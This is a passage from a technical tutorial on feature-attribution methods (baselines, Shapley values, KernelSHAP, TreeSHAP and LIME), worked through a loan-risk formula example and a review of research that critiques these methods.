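For images and text, we have to weigh detail against readability when choosing features. A single pixel rarely matters much, because its neighbours carry almost the same information. Regions are easier to read, but their scores depend on where we draw the borders, an objection Lipton raised to LIME. If a review calls a film "not good", separate scores for the two words don't show that "not" reverses "good", while one score for the phrase doesn't show which word made the difference.

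### What to compare the case with

For a method that satisfies completeness, the baseline determines how many points there are to explain. It can also result in one feature getting all of them. Someone with the same debt and years in the job as our applicant, but no missed payments, scores −2. With that person as the baseline, missed payments get all 12 points of the difference. Sarpong and Commey get a similar result with a product of two features.

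People commonly use zeros as the baseline, but zero can have a meaning. In the loan formula, zero debt and zero missed payments describe a perfect borrower, while zero years in the job describes a risky one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the medical example of a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal but would get a score of zero if the baseline were also zero.

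The same thing happens to black pixels, which computers usually store as zeros. Integrated gradients gives each pixel the score

(value in the image − value in the baseline) × average slope on the path from baseline to image.

With a black baseline, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so the pixel's score is zero regardless of the slope. In a photograph of a killer whale, the method didn't highlight the black parts of the whale. A white baseline would give the white parts a score of zero instead. Removing pixels by painting them black also gives black pixels a score of zero, because it doesn't change them.

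Every alternative has a drawback too:

| Baseline | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or one colour | Simple and cheap | Features that already have this value score zero |
| Average input | One case stands for the whole population | May describe an impossible case |
| Most distant possible image | Every pixel differs from the baseline | Still contains much information about the original |
| Blurred image | Resembles what people mean by missing detail | Favours sharp detail over smooth areas |
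| Random noise | Favours no particular colour | Some pixels match by chance, so it needs averaging over many samples |
| Sample of real cases | Uses values that really occur | Takes more computation |
| Chosen contrast group | Answers a specific question | The scores depend on who is in the group |

Patel used 40 real people as the baseline instead of an average because his data stored occupations as number codes, and an average code would have matched no occupation. A contrast group is useful when the reader already has a comparison in mind. For example, a refused loan applicant might already be comparing themselves with people who got the loan.

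Sturmfels and colleagues compared several of these baselines on 1,000 photographs that an image network had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by score, replaced the highest-ranked ones and measured how fast the raw score for the correct class fell. A faster fall suggests that the network relied on those pixels. Real training images and uniform random noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them, so a baseline may do better when it resembles the test's method of replacing pixels.

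Sturmfels and colleagues also tried removing a box around the centre of the highlighted area. All the baselines then performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph. They did not name a best baseline, and they admit some of their settings were arbitrary.

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. Blurring only partly solves the problem of the whale, because the middle of a large black patch is still black after blurring.

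### How to take a feature away

Covert and colleagues describe each removal method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it combines the results into scores. These choices are independent, so researchers can mix them freely. Most models, like the loan formula, need a value for every feature, so to calculate v(S) we need a rule for assigning values to the features outside S.

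We can fill a gap with one value, or try many values and average the scores. Suppose half of the lender's customers have missed no payments and half have missed two. If we replace the applicant's two missed payments with the average, which is one, the score is 3·1² − 2 = 1, a drop of 9. If we instead calculate the score with zero and with two, we get −2 and 10, which average to 4, a drop of 6. The drops differ because the formula squares the number of missed payments.

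Averaging the outputs better represents not knowing the value, but it takes more runs. We must also decide whether to draw replacements from all customers (a marginal value function) or only from those who match the applicant's known features (a conditional value function).

Masking means marking a feature as missing, for example with a special value. It works best if the model was trained on examples with masked features, so that it learned to treat the mark as "unknown". A model trained without such examples treats a mark such as zero as an ordinary number. Developers can also train a separate model for each set of features, but then the scores no longer describe a single model.

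Some common techniques for removing a feature leave part of it behind. Covert and colleagues note that blurring does not remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. When LIME removes a categorical value from tabular data, it always substitutes a different category, so the output still depends on the original value.

Removing a feature also often creates an off-distribution input, one unlike anything the model saw in training. Real features are related, so replacing one and keeping the rest may create an 18-year-old who has been in the same job for twenty years. Patel warns that LIME can produce people with two occupations or none if it changes the yes-or-no occupation columns separately. The loan formula is the same for every applicant, real or not, but a trained model has had no chance to learn how to handle such cases. If its output falls, we can't tell whether it lost important information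 or the input was just strange. Integrated gradients has this problem too, because an image halfway between a baseline and a photograph is also unnatural.

One remedy is to fill the gap with a generative model, which produces plausible values from the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that somebody then has to check this second model as well. The generative model may also put back what we wanted to remove. If we cut a dog's face out of a photograph and leave the body, a good generator will paint in another dog's face, and the classifier's output may hardly change. Another remedy is to retrain the classifier after each removal so that its training data includes the altered inputs, but this changes the model we wanted to explain.

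### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. The first four settle the output, the features, the baseline and the method of removal. For the loan attribution (12, 12, −2), they would read:

| Item | What to state | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | The formula d·m² − y, raw risk score |
| 2 | Features, grouping and display | Three separate columns, scores shown with their signs |
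| 3 | Baseline | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | Value function or perturbations | Replace a removed feature with its baseline value |

The list includes how the scores are displayed because a display can hide information. The maps by Sturmfels and colleagues show only the size of each pixel's score, so a reader can't see whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The remaining items cover how the method samples or combines features, its mathematical properties, the precision of its estimates, a sanity check, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

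Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. A study could complete all ten items and still explain the wrong output for its readers, because the list doesn't require a reason for each choice. I would also add the rounding of numbers to item 2, which mentions pixels, words and categories. A lender could follow that item fully without revealing that it had grouped applicants' ages before computing the scores.

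## Computing Shapley values

Once we have chosen the output, the features, the baseline and a way to remove features, we can compute v(S) for any set S of known features. We still need a rule that turns these values into one score per feature. For the loan applicant, removing each feature from the complete input gave scores that summed to 12 points too many, and adding each alone to the zero baseline gave 12 points too few. The effect of adding debt depends on whether missed payments have already been added. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages each feature's contribution over every order in which we could add the features.

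### Every order of arrival

We start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the output at the moment we switch it. With the zero baseline, the six possible orders give:

| Order | Debt | Missed payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, years | 0 | 12 | −2 |
| Debt, years, missed payments | 0 | 12 | −2 |
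| Missed payments, debt, years | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| Missed payments, years, debt | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| Years, debt, missed payments | 0 | 12 | −2 |
| Years, missed payments, debt | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| **Average** | **6** | **6** | **−2** |

Whichever of debt and missed payments comes later gets all 12 points, and each comes later in half of the orders, so each scores 6. The three scores (6, 6, −2) add up to 10, as they should.

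Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of features that come before feature i. With n features in total and |S| of them in S, the score is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each set of one feature and ⅓ for the set of two. For debt this gives ⅓·0 + ⅙·12 + ⅙·0 + ⅓·12 = 6.

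The typical approved applicant, (1, 1, 2), scores −1, so with that baseline there are 11 points to explain. Debt adds 2 points if missed payments are at one and 8 points if they are at two, which averages to 5. Missed payments add 3 points before debt is changed and 9 points afterward, which averages to 6. Years in the job are the same for both people and add nothing. The Shapley values are therefore (5, 6, 0).

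### Four conditions with one solution

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* gives four:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the output at the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
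- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

We can get the loan scores from these conditions without listing any orders. Linearity lets us treat d·m² and −y separately. In −y, debt and missed payments are dummies, so years in the job gets −2. In d·m², years in the job is a dummy, and debt and missed payments each add nothing without the other, so symmetry and completeness give them 6 points each.

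With the typical approved applicant as the baseline, changing debt alone adds 2 points, changing missed payments alone adds 3, and changing both adds another 6 on top of those. Each feature's Shapley value is its own points plus half of the shared 6, which again gives 5 for debt and 6 for missed payments. Every value function can be split into pieces like these, one for each set of features, so the four conditions allow only one answer.

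Splitting shared points equally is a convention that can hide differences a reader would care about. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature in this model gets the same score, even if one has a far larger value than the rest.

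Kumar and colleagues also object to linearity, which a game theory textbook they quote calls "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other conditions. Without linearity, we could divide the total equally among the features that aren't dummies. Each of the loan applicant's scores would then be 3⅓, even the one for years in the job, which lowered the risk.

Lundberg and Lee rule out this equal division in another way, using a condition called consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score must not fall. In the loan formula, years in the job subtract 2 points whatever else we know, just as they would in the model f = −y. Consistency therefore requires the same score in both models, but equal division gives −2 in f = −y and 3⅓ in the loan formula. Building on Peyton Young's 1985 theorem, Lundberg and Lee show that consistency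 also leads to Shapley values. This answers much of the complaint about linearity, since consistency is easier to justify to someone who has to read the scores.

### Estimating the average

The formula requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features, and each v(S) may be an average over many replacement cases. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* puts the practical limit for exact calculation at around ten features.

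The simplest remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. In the loan example, the estimate for debt is 12 times the share of sampled orders in which missed payments came first. With ten orders, the chance of a split of 7 to 3 or more uneven is about one in three. A 7 to 3 split gives 8.4 to one feature and 3.6 to the other, although their true scores are equal. The typical error is 1.9 points with ten orders and 0.19 with a thousand, because cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many orders.

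We can check for this error by repeating the calculation with new random orders and seeing how much each score changes. Adding up the scores doesn't reveal it, because the changes along any single order add up to the full 10 points, so the estimates 8.4, 3.6 and −2 do too. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) repeated the calculation 20 times for a linear model with three features, using the conditional value function. The 20 estimates were identical when the features were independent and varied more as the features became more strongly correlated, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every case.

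Repeating the calculation with the same comparison cases also doesn't show how much the scores depend on which cases were drawn. If the baseline is a sample of 40 customers, a different 40 would give somewhat different scores, however many feature orderings we use. To see this error, we have to draw new customers as well as new orderings.

#### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates all the scores together by regression. It looks for scores such that, for each set S, the output at the baseline plus the scores of the features in S comes as close as possible to v(S). It minimises the sum of the squared errors, after multiplying each by the weight

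(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where s is the number of features in S and C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best fit is exactly the Shapley values.

With ten features, a set of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, about seventy times the 0.0014 given to a set of five. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because the effect of a single feature is clearest in them. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice, KernelSHAP requires an exact fit for those two sets, which guarantees completeness.

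Most sets have so little weight that we can leave them out. KernelSHAP draws sets at random according to their weights, then fits the scores to those sets. If we use the same sets to explain many predictions, we need to do most of the matrix calculation only once. But the estimates still contain sampling error, and again we can't detect it by checking their total, because the method fixes the total in advance.

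For the loan formula, all six intermediate sets have the same weight, and the best fit is (6, 6, −2). These scores predict an output of 6 for debt alone, but the actual output is 0. For debt and years together, they predict 4, but the actual output is −2. The predictions are off by 6 points for four of the six sets because no sum of separate scores can reproduce a product. The list of scores omits these errors, which would warn a reader that the features interact.

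#### Trees

Models made of decision trees allow an exact calculation. A tree sends each case through a series of splits, such as debt above or below 20,000, to a leaf, which holds the output. To find v(S), the original TreeSHAP algorithm follows the applicant's own branch wherever the tree splits on a feature in S. At every other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. Each leaf's contribution to v(S) depends only on the features that the tree uses on the way to that leaf, so the algorithm can work through the leaves instead of all 2ⁿ sets. Many tree models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and by linearity, we can add up the trees' scores in the same way.

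TreeSHAP is "exact" only in the sense that it doesn't sample orders or sets. The branch shares still only approximate what the known features imply about the unknown ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland found in simulations that TreeSHAP can be highly inaccurate when features depend on each other. A newer version uses the marginal value function, so two analysts who both report "TreeSHAP scores" may have calculated different quantities.

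### Should an unused feature get credit?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, which uses only cases that match the known features. Because this function is hard to estimate, they approximated it with the marginal one, which uses all cases. The two give the same scores if the features are independent, but can give very different scores otherwise.

Suppose a model outputs its first feature, f = x₁, and never uses its second feature, x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁. Both features average zero, and we want to explain the prediction for the input (1, 1).

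| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores of x₁ and x₂** | **1 and 0** | **½ and ½** |

The only difference is in the third row. If x₂ is 1, then x₁ must also be 1, and the conditional version uses this information.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to defend the marginal version. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, they argue, we should set it ourselves and leave the others as they usually are, since changing an input in a computer doesn't change the person it describes. The marginal version does this without requiring us to know how debt and missed payments affect each other in real life. They conclude that SHAP's approximation was right but its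 stated definition was wrong, so better estimates of the conditional average would make the software worse.

The example also exposes a gap in the argument from axioms, which guarantee nothing about the model itself unless we choose a v that reflects it. The conditional version gives ½ to x₂, which the model ignores, yet it satisfies the dummy condition because that condition applies only to features that add nothing to v, and x₂ adds something.

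*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* argues for the conditional version. v(S) is meant to be what we would predict if we knew only the features in S, and the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. Aas, Jullum and Løland developed ways to estimate it and found them more accurate than KernelSHAP in simulations. But they measured accuracy against the true conditional scores, so the simulations don't test whether those scores are the right ones to estimate.

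A stronger objection to the marginal version is that it creates off-distribution inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third feature is always the product of the first two, so replacing it alone produces an impossible case. They also describe an attack that exploits such inputs. A model can discriminate against real people but behave harmlessly on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP creates, so the discrimination doesn't show up in the scores.

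Chen and colleagues tested both versions and argue that each suits a different purpose. Scores can be "true to the model", which a refused borrower needs, or "true to the data", which helps a scientist who uses the model to study the world.

For the borrower, they trained a linear model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in the prediction when we set that feature to its average. The test still shows that conditional scores can waste a borrower's effort by pointing to features the model doesn't use.

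In the scientist's case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did, because they shared credit within each group. But the marginal scores also improved when the team switched to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

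Conditional scores can also help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got a conditional score even though it wasn't an input, because it correlates with the inputs. Conditional scores could similarly show that a lender's model depends on race through postcodes. They would not show whether race itself was an input, which an auditor could check with marginal scores or the list of inputs.

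#### Copies and causes

Another problem with conditional scores is that they depend on which columns we include. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a redundant copy of one feature can change the scores of all the others. Suppose the lender stores missed payments twice and, as in the conditional version, knowing either column is as good as knowing both. Debt now gets the 12 shared points unless it comes before both columns, as it does in a third of the orders. Its score rises from 6 to 8, while the total for missed payments falls from 6 to 4, or 2 per column, even though the formula and the applicant are the same.

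If we know which feature causes which, we can use that to divide the credit. Asymmetric Shapley values keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂ in the earlier example, this leaves one order, and x₁ gets the whole point. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes v(S) to reflect what would happen if somebody set the features in S in the real world. Marginal scores are often called "interventional", but they involve interventions only on the model's inputs, not on a person's life. Both causal methods need causal knowledge that a lender may not have, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation.

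Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, reject the idea of a single correct notion of importance. They show that "the model ignores this feature" and "this feature adds no information to the others" are equivalent if the features fully determine the outcome, none of them is redundant and some technical conditions hold. The equivalence fails when x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁. Neither feature adds information once we know the other, but the model ignores only x₂.

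Shapley values are therefore a poor way to choose which features to drop. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes a chain in which x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and only x₃ influences the outcome directly. The first feature is useless for prediction once we know the third, but it still gets a positive score because it helps in orders where it comes first. The paper proposes replacing the average over orders with the minimum, which is zero for redundant features. This works only if a feature that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger one. Debt in the loan formula breaks this condition because it adds nothing by itself but adds 12 points after missed payments.

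### A deciding feature that scores zero

The most radical objection applies to both value functions, since it holds even when all features are independent. Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have argued that exact Shapley values can rank features misleadingly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −½ when the second is 0 and 3/2 when it is 1.

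We want to explain the output of 1 for the input (1, 1). When the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If all four inputs are equally likely, v is ¾ when we know neither feature, 1 when we know only the first, 5/4 when we know only the second, and 1 when we know both.

- The first feature adds ¼ if it comes first and −¼ if it comes second, so its score is 0.
- The second feature adds ½ if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is ¼.

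Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the output. Here the only such set contains just the first feature, which is the one that scores zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by Marques-Silva and Huang, gives an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models whose output can change only gradually.

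*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) presents such examples as disproof of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature without influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. The criticism is fair to the claim's wording, but the dummy condition itself concerns features that add nothing to any set, and the second feature does affect the output when the first is unknown. The condition also doesn't imply that a feature with a score of zero has no influence.

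#### The departure from the average

SHAP's defenders can reply that the scores answer a different question, which is why the output differs from the average prediction. That average is ¾ here, so there is only ¼ to explain. Depending on whether we already know the other feature, learning that the second feature is 1 raises our expectation by ½ or leaves it unchanged, while learning that the first is 1 raises or lowers it by ¼.

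The reply is correct, but the zero still misleads anyone who reads it as "unimportant". Comparing (1, 1) with each of the four inputs separately shows what the zero hides. The first feature scores ½ compared with (0, 0) and −½ compared with (0, 1). In the other two comparisons, the feature has the same value in both inputs, so it scores 0. Reporting the spread of these four scores along with their average would show that the first feature matters.

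It is also doubtful that many people want to know why an output differs from the average. Kumar and colleagues read a SHAP explanation as an answer to "why this output and not the average one?" and point out that no actual case need have the average output. In this tree, none does, since the only outputs are −½, 1 and 3/2. They also give an example with a single feature, where the output is 2 − (x − 1)² and the average is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature scores 2. That score could lead someone to think wrongly that a higher x would increase the output, which is already at its maximum.

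#### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's average but replace v. In their version, which goes back to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output and 0 if it doesn't. The first feature in the tree then scores 1 and the second scores 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

Checking such a guarantee is feasible for some kinds of model. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) used logic solvers to find smallest sufficient sets of pixels for small networks that read handwritten digits. For more complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' tool nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample may still break the guarantee.

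The overlap between the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP varied widely across eleven data sets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap was 0 for images of digits but 0.84 for a small data set about irises, so the reported finding of essentially no correlation is too sweeping. The two methods answer different questions, so we should expect them to disagree, and the comparison doesn't show which one a reader needs.

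The corrected scores depend on which values we consider possible, just as SHAP scores depend on the baseline. In the loan example, the lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 1. If applicants can have any number of years in their job, no two of this applicant's features guarantee a refusal, because a large enough improvement in the third would reverse it. All three features are needed, and each scores ⅓. If nobody can have more than ten years in the job, debt and missed payments alone guarantee the refusal, since the risk score is at least 12 − 10 = 2. Debt and missed payments then score ½ each, and years in the job scores 0.

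Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, accept that a v with only two values is coarse, because it gives 0 to every set of features that fails to guarantee the output, however close the set comes. They propose a version that gives a set a higher value the more it rules out small changes that would alter the prediction. The resulting scores still cannot be negative, so they could not show that the two years in the job had counted in the applicant's favour.

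## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

KernelSHAP gets its scores by fitting a sum to the model's outputs on altered inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published a year earlier, uses the same kind of regression but gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The result is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case.

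The method has five steps:

1. Make many variations of the input.
2. Run the model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few features to the weighted results.
5. Report its coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, the explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model, πₓ measures closeness to the input x, L is the surrogate's error near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, the error is

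L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the variations z, and z′ is a readable version of z, such as a list of the words it contains. D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Only very similar variations count when σ is small, and more count as σ grows, until nearly all of them do.

In the 2016 paper, Ω limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of those K. LIME doesn't satisfy completeness, because nothing in the objective requires it.

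### Text, images and tables

For text, the variations are copies of the document with some words deleted, and the surrogate's features record which words remain. The explanation therefore consists of words, even though the model may convert them into hundreds of numbers that a reader can't interpret. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys some of them out. An explanation can express only what these features capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches can't explain.

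Tables are harder, because a number can't be present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles them. It divides each numerical feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data. To create each variation (5,000 by default), it picks a range at random for each feature and draws a value from that range. The surrogate only receives whether each value falls in the same range as the applicant's. Two applicants in the same ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ.

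Changing the number of ranges can also reduce a feature's score to zero, even though the model uses the feature. Suppose the formula subtracts one point for each year in the job, the lender's customers range evenly from zero to ten years, and an applicant has 4.5. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when a model multiplies a feature by a fixed weight, the feature's score is that weight times the gap between the average of the applicant's range and the average of the other ranges. With four ranges, years in the job scores about 1.7. With five, the applicant falls in the middle range, where the gap is zero, so the score is zero.

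### The loan applicant at different widths

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analysed a simpler version of LIME that we can work out by hand. It has no ranges, no weights and no limit on the number of features. It draws the variations from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around the applicant, so close variations are more common and don't need extra weight. If every feature has the same spread s, then with enough variations each coefficient approaches

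cov(feature, output) / s²,

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this equals the model's average slope over the neighbourhood.

The applicant's slopes were 4, 12 and −1, and averaging changes only the first, the slope for debt. That slope is m², which averages 4 + s² if m varies around 2 with spread s. The slope for missed payments, 2dm, still averages 12 because debt and missed payments vary independently. The coefficients are therefore (4 + s², 12, −1).

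| Spread s | Debt | Missed payments | Years in job | Share of output variance the fit explains | Variations with negative missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 12 | −1 | 95% | Almost none |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | −1 | 83% | 2% |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | −1 | 40% | 25% |

Missed payments lead at the narrow settings and debt leads at the widest, s = 3. But at s = 3, more than half of the variations have a negative debt, a negative number of missed payments or negative years in the job. The formula squares missed payments, so it treats minus two like two, and this flattens the fitted line for that feature. Debt leads only because of these impossible applicants, since missed payments lead by about 32 to 16 if we discard them and fit again.

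### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction used at most ten words, then checked how many of those words LIME found. It found more than 90% on average. The test did not check whether the words' scores were the right size.

They also asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects. It relied on coincidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. The second, trained with many such words removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy alone would have picked the worse classifier. Online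 workers with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing explanations, and did so more often with LIME than with a method that removed words one at a time. In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in total.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of huskies and wolves in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light area at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned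 snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment shows that explanations can help people recognise a blatant fault, but not how often LIME reveals faults that nobody planted. It also had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the same pictures twice.

### Different runs, different scores

LIME draws new variations each time it runs, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. The 2016 paper described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later researchers found otherwise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this by repeating LIME on one case and recording which features it selected. *S-LIME* (2021) reported differing explanations for a single prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and noted that selecting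 features with the lasso makes the problem worse.

The size of the problem depends on the number of variations. In Patel's study of income predictions, which used 5,000 variations and 12 features, the rankings from two LIME runs had a typical correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The top three features were usually the same, so someone who reads only those would rarely notice a difference. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ten runs on each of 100 pictures and found an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some studies use far fewer variations, such as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), which used 200 per prediction.

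In the loan example, the width also affects how reliably a run ranks the inputs. At s = 3, the true coefficients of debt and missed payments are 13 and 12, and a run with 1,000 variations would put them in the wrong order roughly a quarter of the time. At s = 1, even a run with 200 variations would almost always put them in the right order.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random draws, makes the output repeatable but doesn't reduce the error. Drawing more variations reduces it, and *S-LIME* uses a statistical test to decide how many are enough. *Green LIME* (2025) chooses the variations according to a planned design instead of at random. Another approach avoids random sampling by using only the training data. *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that this gives stable results but may fit the model badly where there are few training cases.

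### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

We can't choose the width by generating more variations. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on German credit data and ran LIME with two widths, one half the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. A lender could therefore tell an applicant that a feature counted for or against them depending on a setting the applicant never sees.

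With the default width for tables, the surrogate is hardly local. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives this width as ¾√n for n features, so under the standard weighting, a variation that falls outside the applicant's range on every feature still gets about 41% of the full weight. Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless consider a large width satisfactory, because the coefficients shrink to zero at very small widths and can change sign at intermediate ones. A large width avoids that instability, but the surrogate then describes the model's behaviour over much of the data.

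Fitting a simple model around one prediction can give credit to features that played no part in that prediction. Amoukou and Brunel built a model that uses one pair of features when a switch is negative and another pair when it is positive. When the switch was negative, LIME still gave a score to a feature from the unused pair.

*OptiLIME* automates the choice of width by balancing a good fit against stable scores. This may produce a better regression, but it can't determine whether the reader cares about small or large changes.

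Other papers replace LIME's linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses a non-linear one, which reduced the average local error by 64.8% compared with LIME, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-based one. These surrogates can capture curves and interactions that a linear model misses, but they may no longer provide one number per feature, which is what made LIME easy to read.

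It is hard to say which remedy works best. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogued nearly 50 variants, but half of the surveyed work came without code, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME.

### Noticing a bad fit

The surrogate's local accuracy is the easiest thing to check. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with more weight given to inputs closer to the original. In the loan example, R² falls from 0.83 at s = 1 to 0.40 at s = 3, a sign that one straight line no longer describes the formula well. Low values are common in practice. Patel found a median of 0.545, with a fifth of explanations below 0.5.

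R² only measures the fit to the variations that LIME drew, including any impossible ones, so a high R² is not enough. It is also weak evidence that the scores are stable. When Patel grouped ages into three equal ranges, the median R² barely changed, but the scores for age changed by more than chance would explain.

The next check is to repeat the explanation with several random seeds and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this by averaging the rank correlation over every pair of runs. A few runs may be enough, since *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability measure for LIME changed little with the number of runs. If two features keep swapping places between runs, we should report them as tied or draw more variations.

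Finally, we can halve and double the width. If the ranking changes, as it does for the loan applicant, we have to state which neighbourhood the explanation describes. We can also look at a few of the variations. At s = 3, this would quickly turn up an applicant with minus one missed payments, which is impossible.

### When a surrogate is the better choice

A surrogate is most useful when we can run a model but can't see inside it, and want to know how it responds to changes of a particular size. For example, a lender might choose variations that cover the changes an applicant could realistically make within a year. Gradients describe only tiny changes, so they can't show how the model responds to larger ones. They are no help with a random forest, whose output changes in steps and so has zero slope almost everywhere.

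Surrogates are also useful when the features people can read differ from the model's own. For example, a surrogate can score words instead of the numbers that encode them, or whole sentences of a language model's prompt. KernelSHAP can use such features too, but its scores divide up the difference between the prediction and a baseline. LIME is preferable if the reader has no natural baseline and only wants a short list of the features that matter for similar inputs.

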